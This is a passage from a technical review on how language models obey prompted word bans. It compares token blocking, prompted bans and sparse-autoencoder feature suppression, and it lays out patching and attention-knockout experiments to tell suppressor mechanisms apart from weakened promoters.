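- *Token blocking.* The program sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity. One version blocks them before the model starts writing. The other checks each completed word, and goes back to replace it if it is forbidden.
- *Feature suppression.* At layer 29 of Gemma's 34, a sparse autoencoder identifies the feature that responds most strongly to each forbidden word. The researchers push the activations away from the average direction of these features at every step. The prompt does not mention the forbidden words.

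The table shows the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules. A description that used the target word itself counted as a failure, although the prompt did not explicitly rule this out.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Prompted ban | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
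| Words checked during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Features suppressed | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Almost all the remaining failures under token blocking came from using the target word. Feature suppression was much less reliable. Gemma used a forbidden word verbatim in 31.4% of descriptions, compared with 2.6% under the prompted ban and 52.1% with no ban. Averaging the features may partly explain this, because with five features at right angles to each other, each direction receives only a fifth of the strength of the intervention. Candussio and colleagues also point out that a feature can represent a word clearly without much influencing whether the model writes it.

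### How the descriptions differed

To measure how informative the descriptions were, the researchers asked each model to guess the target. The table gives the percentage of Gemma's descriptions for which the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely tokens.

| How words were forbidden | Gemma guessing | GPT-OSS-20B guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompted ban | 11.3% | 3.6% |
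| Tokens blocked in advance | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Words checked during writing | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Features suppressed | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Human guessers were also correct most often with token blocking (38.1%), followed by feature suppression (31.0%) and the prompted ban (23.4%). These percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. With samples this small, the difference between blocking and prompting could be due to chance.

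Candussio and colleagues suggest that a prompted model becomes too cautious and gives little information, while blocking forbidden words as the model writes forces it to find precise paraphrases. Blocking is close to a separate suppressor that acts only at the last step, because it removes the forbidden words and leaves everything else unchanged. If a prompted ban did only that, it should produce descriptions about as informative as those produced under blocking. Gemma's descriptions were less informative under the prompted ban, which suggests that the ban also changes how the model plans or words them.

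This argument assumes that the model did not see the list of forbidden words while the program was blocking them. It is also less convincing for GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning. Gemma guessed the target from that model's descriptions more often when the program checked words during writing (24.7%) than when the prompt banned them (18.6%), but 17.5% of the checked descriptions contained the target. When GPT-OSS-20B did the guessing, it was right less often with the program (2.1%) than with the prompt (3.6%).

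The relatively high guessing rates for feature suppression also have two possible explanations. The researchers conclude that feature suppression preserves the associations a model needs to describe the target. But the descriptions still contained many forbidden words, which are usually good clues and could also have raised the guessing rates. Comparing only the descriptions that followed the rules would show which explanation is better.

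The clearest difference was the language of the answers. Prompted descriptions stayed in Italian, but 6.35% of those written with token blocking switched language, as did 44.83% of those written with feature suppression. Some descriptions were also fluent but wrong. Gemma described *semolino* (semolina) as a small, hard bump on the skin with feature suppression, and as a drop of salty liquid with token blocking.

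Subtraction can have such side effects because it changes more than the unwanted word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes what happens when an experimenter subtracts a concept's contribution directly from the logits:

$$\ell_v \to \ell_v - s\,a_c[v]$$

Here $a_c[v]$ measures how strongly concept $c$ promotes token $v$, and $s$ is the strength of the subtraction. If $s$ is 2 and $a_c[v]$ is −1.5, the logit of $v$ rises by 3, which makes its odds about 20 times as high. Tokens unrelated to the concept can gain this way and may dominate the text. Something similar could explain the language switching, especially if the features for Italian words also carry information about Italian. However, Candussio and colleagues intervened several layers before the output, so this is only a guess.

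### From a working intervention to the model's own mechanism

Token blocking kept forbidden words out almost perfectly by setting their logits to minus infinity, but this doesn't show that a model obeys a written ban the same way. The success of vector subtraction is equally weak evidence about how written bans work.

Better evidence would require showing, on prompts where X is likely, that a written ban moves the activations away from X and that reversing this movement makes the model produce X again. Yoon and colleagues ran a comparable test for negation by subtracting the negation signal, with partial success. But an average vector may describe individual prompts poorly. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering shifted 29–43% of samples opposite to the intended direction.

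A vector's direction also doesn't identify the components that wrote it. The change that a ban causes at a given position is the sum of the changes in what every earlier component wrote there:

$$v = \sum_j \left(o_j^{\text{ban}} - o_j^{\text{no ban}}\right)$$

where $o_j$ is the output of component $j$. In the two-dimensional example, weaker promoters and a separate suppressor could both produce the vector (−6, 0).

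Before the last layer, a signal at right angles to X doesn't show that a model is promoting a replacement. A controller might write such a signal to make later promoters of X contribute less. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models choose which software tool to use, reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.24 between useful steering vectors and the corresponding output directions in models trained to follow instructions. At the last layer, the part of the vector at right angles to the output direction was much less effective than the full vector, because almost no later processing could use it. At earlier layers, researchers have to trace what individual heads and MLPs do with the signal to tell a controller from a replacement.

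## What attention and patching results would separate the accounts

Any single result tends to fit more than one account, so separating the accounts takes several experiments on the same model and prompts. Six would probably be enough. The prompts should make X a very likely answer, like the high-pressure prompts used with Qwen2.5-7B.

Each question needs three versions. For the capital of France, with "Paris" as X, they could be:

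| Version | Added to the question |
|---|---|
| Ban on X | "Do not say Paris." |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not say floor." |
| Unrelated ban and a mention of X | "The last user asked about Paris. Do not say floor." |

Both control versions allow X, and together they account for general reactions to "Do not say" and for the mere mention of "Paris".

### Finding the promoters

The experimenter looks for the components that promote X in runs where X is allowed, ablating attention heads and groups of MLP neurons in turn and listing those whose removal lowers the logit of X. Elhelo and Geva provide a good example of this step: they removed the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B and used random heads for comparison.

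Some components will promote X only indirectly. For example, a head may carry information about "France" to the answer position without directly raising the logit of "Paris". Such a head is still a promoter, because later MLPs depend on that information to produce the word.

The experimenter should choose the promoters using half of the questions and take all later measurements on the other half. A component may be chosen partly by luck, because its output happened to favour X in those runs. It would then tend to favour X less in the matching runs with the ban, so it would seem to weaken even if the ban had no effect on it.

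### The promoters' share

The second experiment compares the ban on X with the unrelated ban. Let $c_i$ be the amount that component $i$ writes directly towards X, as direct logit attribution measures it, and let $P$ be the set of promoters. The change in the logit of X splits into two parts:

$$\Delta \ell_X = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in P}\left(c_i^{\text{ban}} - c_i^{\text{allowed}}\right)}_{\text{promoters}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \notin P}\left(c_i^{\text{ban}} - c_i^{\text{allowed}}\right)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

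The *promoters' share* is the promoters' part divided by the whole change:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in P}\left(c_i^{\text{ban}} - c_i^{\text{allowed}}\right)}{\Delta \ell_X}$$

| | Promoters | Everything else | Change in the logit of X | Promoters' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pathway | 12 → 6 | 0 → 0 | −6 | 1 |
| Separate suppressor | 12 → 12 | 0 → −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Equal mixture | 12 → 9 | 0 → −3 | −6 | 0.5 |

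If a controller turns the promoters' attention away from "France", its effect appears in the promoters' part and the share is still 1.

The share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the promoters fall by 8 and backup heads restore 2, the share is 8/6, or 1.33. If naming X strengthens the promoters by 2 while a suppressor writes −8, the share is −0.33. On a prompt where the logit of X barely changes, the division gives a huge and meaningless number, so it is better to sum each part over all prompts before dividing.

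A head that promotes X without the ban but opposes it under the ban needs a separate rule. In the earlier example, one head writes +5 with or without the ban, and another goes from +1 to −2. Both count as promoters, so the formula gives weakening a share of 1, even though most of the fall happens after the second head has dropped below zero. If a promoter's fall counts as weakening only until it reaches zero, the share is 1/3. Splitting a head's output by the position it reads from also helps. A head that still writes +5 after reading "France", and now also writes −2 after reading the banned word, has not weakened as a promoter.

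The final rescaling can distort the split because it divides every contribution by the size of the final vector. If the ban made that vector 10% larger, a promoter's contribution would seem to drop from 12 to 10.9 even if its output stayed the same. The experimenter can avoid this by using the same scaling factor for both runs and reporting the effect of the changed factor separately.

Under pure replacement, the logit of X doesn't change and the share is zero divided by zero. The rival's logit therefore needs its own measurement. The lead of X over its rival R changes by

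$$\Delta \ell_X - \Delta \ell_R$$

and replacement is responsible for the part that comes from $\Delta \ell_R$. Both logits also need a common reference point. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, which would work here too.

The word that ranks first when X is banned has usually risen a little in score on that prompt, so tracking only that word would exaggerate how much the ban promotes a replacement. Tracking the runner-up from the run where X is allowed avoids this bias but would miss an entirely new alternative, so the experimenter should report both.

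### Holding the promoters in place

The share measures what changed, but not whether the ban depends on that change. The third experiment therefore keeps the ban in the prompt but fixes the promoters' outputs at the answer position to the values they had when X was allowed. If the ban works only by weakening the promoters, it should now fail. The experiment also handles controllers correctly, because one that acts through the promoters loses its effect.

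The path patching should leave the other components able to change in response to the restored outputs. If those outputs can affect only the final logit, X must gain exactly what the promoters had lost, apart from rescaling, and the result would only repeat the split. Replacing the entire residual stream after the last layer is uninformative for a similar reason, because it must restore the original output.

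The attention weights in the unpatched layers should also be free to change. Zhou and colleagues fixed them, which is reasonable for finding out which layers matter. But a copy-suppressing head with fixed attention could not respond to the restored promoters, so the ban would look weaker than it is.

In the equal mixture from the table, restoring the promoters gives X a logit of 12 − 3 = 9, the same as its rival's, so its probability is 0.50. If the suppressor always subtracts a third of what the promoters write, it now subtracts 4, which gives X a logit of 8 and a probability of 0.27.

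A very long list of promoters would also make the test worthless, because holding every component in place would restore the original output whatever the mechanism. Holding an equally large random set of other components in place provides a baseline. It is also useful to run the reverse experiment, copying the promoters' outputs under the ban into a run where X is allowed. If this suppresses X as much as a real ban does, weakening the promoters is enough to suppress it.

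Yoon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on negation. They restored five heads and 256 neurons in Gemma 3 12B, but some of those components may promote the alternative or oppose the original answer.

### Looking for a dissociation

If suppressors are separate from promoters, it should be possible to damage one without the other. The candidates for the fourth experiment are components that are not on the list of promoters and that write less towards X, or more against it, under the ban on X than under the unrelated ban. Ablating them should break the ban but leave the model just as able to say "Paris" when it is allowed to.

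The experimenter needs to use the same kind of ablation in both situations, such as replacing outputs with those from unrelated text. Outputs from the unrelated-ban run would undo the ban, but copying them into that same run would change nothing, so permitted use would stay intact whichever account is correct.

Ablating the candidate suppressors together is best, because removing them one at a time could miss much of a large group's effect. When Wang and colleagues patched components in Llama 2 as a group, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, though the two were close for small groups, especially in the larger models.

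A test of permitted use should measure more than the probability of "Paris". The ablated model should also answer other questions correctly and follow other instructions, such as a request to answer in one word. If it ignores all instructions, the ablated components process instructions in general. A true suppressor might still fail part of this check because it also affects ordinary text, as does L10H7, the head that McDougall and colleagues studied.

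A controller can pass the whole test, because removing it would let the promoters produce "Paris" under a ban and would make no difference when "Paris" is allowed. The dissociation therefore has to be interpreted together with the result of holding the promoters fixed. The next table gives the probability of X in the toy example after three interventions, assuming that the remaining components don't respond.

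| | Ban, no intervention | Promoters of X held | Components opposing X removed | Promoters of the rival held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pathway | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Separate suppressor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Equal mixture | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Replacement | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Under the shared-pathway account, no component writes against X, so there is nothing to remove in the third column. Removing the controller instead would return the probability to 0.95.

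### Testing the same components on other words

A mechanism for obeying bans should work for more than one word. In the fifth experiment, researchers could identify the suppressors using bans on cities, then ablate them under bans on other kinds of words. Rana's prompt groups would suit this well. If ablating the same components breaks the bans on "Paris", "beans" (from "Spill the beans") and "nails" (what a hammer drives in), those components can hardly be just for recalling capitals.

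Averaging over many words is a weaker test. The ranking of components in Llama 2 is an average over thousands of facts, so components that suppress many different answers rank higher. But the average doesn't show how well components chosen for one group of words would work on another, and some heads clearly attend to certain words more than others, like the one that tends to attend to "California". Wang and colleagues also found a version of their attack for "Trump", in which the system message describes an assistant "to Trump" and the question asks for the 45th US president. They don't report whether the same heads were responsible.

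A component can look specialised only because researchers first found it in a specialised task. McDougall and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens, where some heads lower the logit of the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence. L10H7 scored highest of the model's heads both on this measure and on suppressing names. The two tasks have little in common except that the model is about to copy something.

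Results on other words aren't enough to decide between the accounts. Controllers can be general too, as the negation signal in Gemma seems to be. A model could also have a different suppressor for each common word, which would fail this test but still be separate from the promoters.

### Blocking attention to the ban

The sixth experiment traces how the ban reaches the answer. In one run, the experimenter stops the answer position from attending to any word of the ban, and in another, to the banned word alone. Zhou and colleagues describe a suitable method, attention knockout, which masks chosen positions so that attention heads can't read them. Their own attention-sink ablation is too broad for this experiment because it blocks almost the whole prompt, including words like "France" that the promoters depend on.

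Attention heads cannot attend to later positions, so in the prompt "Do not say Paris", the positions of "Do not say" cannot contain anything about "Paris". The position of "Paris" can contain both the word and the fact that it is forbidden.

- If blocking "Paris" alone breaks the ban, the answer position gets the identity of the forbidden word directly from there, as a copy-suppressing head would.
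- If blocking "Paris" has little effect but blocking the whole ban breaks it, words after "Paris" in the instruction probably carry the information. Rana's instruction, for example, continues with "anywhere in your answer".
- If neither has much effect, the model has already passed the information on to positions outside the ban, such as those of the question. The experimenter then has to block attention from those positions to the ban as well.

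Repeating this for small groups of layers would show where the model reads the ban. In Qwen, the patching results suggest that blocking attention in the last few layers should matter, since those layers can reapply much of the ban by themselves.

Attention weights add up to 1, so masking one position increases the attention to the others. The leading suppressor head in Llama 2 gives the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention, and masking that word makes the head's attention to every other position about 2.3 times as large. If masking made a promoter head attend more to "France", that head would make "Paris" more likely even if no suppressor had been weakened. The experimenter can avoid this problem by sending the freed attention to the uninformative first token.

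### What attention has to add

Blocking attention can show that reading the banned word matters, but it doesn't show what a head does with it. At the answer position, the direct contribution of one head to the logit of X is

$$c(X) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, s_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention to position $j$, and $s_j$ is the change in the logit of X that full attention to that position would produce. With half its attention on the banned word, a head lowers the logit of X by 2 if $s_j$ is −4, and raises it by 2 if $s_j$ is +4. If $s_j$ is zero, the head may still be a controller, which only path patching through later components can show.

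An attention result should count as evidence for a suppressor only if changing the attention changes the banned word's logit and if what the head writes after reading that word directly lowers that logit. Neither is known for the head in Llama 3.1 8B that gave banned concepts 6.8 percentage points more attention in Ramnauth and Scassellati's study. The same extra attention at the answer position would directly lower the logit by 1 only if full attention to the word lowered it by about 15.

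The shared-pathway account needs a similar check. If a promoter head attends less to "France" under the ban, the experimenter can restore only its attention weights. If "Paris" then recovers, the reduced attention contributed to the suppression. If "Paris" recovers only when the experimenter restores the value vectors, the ban has instead changed the information stored at "France".

### Self-repair

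Self-repair may keep a promoter off the list if other components compensate when it is removed. If the ban weakens that promoter, the drop in its contribution counts as part of "everything else", so the measured share for promoters is too low. The dissociation experiment can also miss a suppressor that has a backup.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures the compensation as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

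where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly between individual tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the right word became more likely after the ablation. A correction based on the average would therefore be wrong for many prompts.

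Part of the compensation, perhaps 30%, needs no backup component at all. Ablating a head usually makes the final vector smaller, and the final rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. With scaling factors $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no response from later components,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a token has a logit of 12, a head contributes 0.5 to it and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.27, so the 2% change in scale hides almost half of the head's effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most, replacing its output with zeros shrank the scaling factor on all of those tokens, and replacing it with the head's output from other text shrank the factor on about 91%. Zeros can also change the factor much more, so output from other text is the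 safer replacement.

The main control is to run each ablation twice, once with later components free to respond and once with them and the scaling factor frozen. The difference between the two results measures the self-repair. The experimenter should also record which components responded and ablate them together with the original one. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one layer typically affects only a few later ones, so this may be manageable. In GPT-2 small, up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the prediction error passes through a single head, L11H10.

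### Effects that pass from one component to the next

Suppose promoting heads add 4 to the logit of X, and a later MLP adds 2 for every 1 it receives. Without a ban, the logit is 4 + 8 = 12. Under the ban, a suppressor between the heads and the MLP writes −1. The MLP now receives 3 and adds 6, so the logit is 4 − 1 + 6 = 9.

The logit has fallen by 3, and 2 of that comes from a smaller contribution by the MLP, which is a promoter. By the definitions used so far, the promoters' share is therefore 0.67. But a single head that writes against X causes the whole fall, including the drop in the MLP's contribution, so it would be wrong to conclude that the ban mainly interferes with recalling the word.

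The control experiment is the kind of path patching proposed earlier for the last MLP in Qwen. The suppressor head is partly a controller if restoring everything the MLP receives from it returns the MLP's contribution to 8, but restoring only the part that points directly against X does not.

A study should report each suppressor's direct effect on X (here −1) and its total effect (here −3). The suppressor looks minor without the total effect, and readers need the direct effect to tell it apart from a controller.

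### Activations the model never produces

Holding the promoters fixed makes some components behave as if "Paris" were allowed while others behave as if it were forbidden. This mixture never occurs when the model runs normally, so later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the ban.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods push activations outside their natural range. They show how easily this happens with an example in which all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin.

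An unusual activation is harmless if later layers are unaffected by the unusual part, since the result is the same as without it. It is dangerous if it switches on a pathway that is inactive in normal use and happens to produce the expected answer, because the experimenter would then attribute the answer to the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could notice when a patch succeeds through a pathway that is inactive on the test prompts. They planted such pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, so that they could switch them off and see which successful patches had depended on them. In a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the misleading patches, because these were often closer to natural activations than the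 sound patches were.

Liu and Chen's own check uses the MLP neurons that come after the patch. They record each neuron's normal range in natural runs that give the same answer, repeat the patch with every neuron confined to its range, and measure how much of the effect disappears. When the hidden pathway pushed neurons out of their normal range, the check ranked a misleading success above a sound one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it did so 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

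This check would be worth running whenever holding the promoters appears to break a ban. A simpler control is a sham patch between two prompts that both allow "Paris", such as one that bans "floor" and one that bans "table". It mixes activations in the same way but shouldn't affect "Paris". If it shifts the logit by 2, an effect of 2 in the real experiment means very little. The effect should also be compared with ordinary numerical noise. In Rana's main experiment, changing the batch shifted the next-word probability for the same prompt by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18.

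### Patching a single direction

Some methods replace only one direction of an activation, often one found by training. The replacement can produce an effect through a part of the activation that the ban never changes. Liu and Chen credit Makelov and colleagues with the first constructed example, and note that Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

A two-dimensional example shows how it works. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation differs by 2 between the ban and the unrelated ban, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate would change the answer, but it is the same in both runs. Now the experimenter patches along the diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the runs is $(2, 0)$, and the part of it along the diagonal is

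$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1)$$

The patch therefore moves the second coordinate by 1 and changes the answer, although neither coordinate explains how the ban works. Replacing the entire activation would have changed only the coordinate that later layers do not use.

Search procedures are good at finding such directions when they exist. Liu and Chen trained the search on models with planted pathways. In the "he" and "she" task, when the pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of successful patches got most of their effect from them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended comparably on unusual neuron activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful patches in a grammar task depended on such activity when the search was restricted to directions away from the main signal and patched the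 last token. The restriction makes failures more likely, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary patching. The result is still relevant to a study of bans in Qwen, which would patch the same position.

Replacing the full output of each component, as in the experiments above, avoids this problem. If a study uses a single direction, the experimenter should split it into the part that later layers ignore and the part they use. The part they use should differ between the ban and the unrelated ban in natural runs, and should be enough to produce the effect on its own. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen also penalised unnatural later activity during the search. This cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but did not prevent the false successes of the restricted search.

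### Which tests researchers have run

None of the four studies of bans in the table below completed any of the six experiments. Wang and colleagues made most of the measurements needed for the promoters' share, but did not identify the promoters. Their repair of the California attack provides half of a dissociation, on a single prompt. Rana split the logit of X by layer with and without the ban, and undid the ban in one attention layer at a time. He did not patch individual heads or block attention, leaving both to future work.

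Mann and colleagues' ablations lack matching runs where X is allowed, and Ramnauth and Scassellati did not intervene inside the model.

The table also includes two studies that did not ban anything. Zhou and colleagues ablated whole layers of attention instead of individual promoters or suppressors. McDougall and colleagues relied on earlier work to identify the promoters in the names task, and removed what L10H7 reads from most positions.

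| Study | Promoters found | Fall in X split | Promoters held | Dissociation | Same components, other words | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Rana, Qwen2.5-7B | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Mann and colleagues, Llama 3 | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati, Llama 3.1 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
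| Zhou and colleagues, negation | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| McDougall and colleagues, no ban | Already known | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes | One head |
| Still undone for bans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
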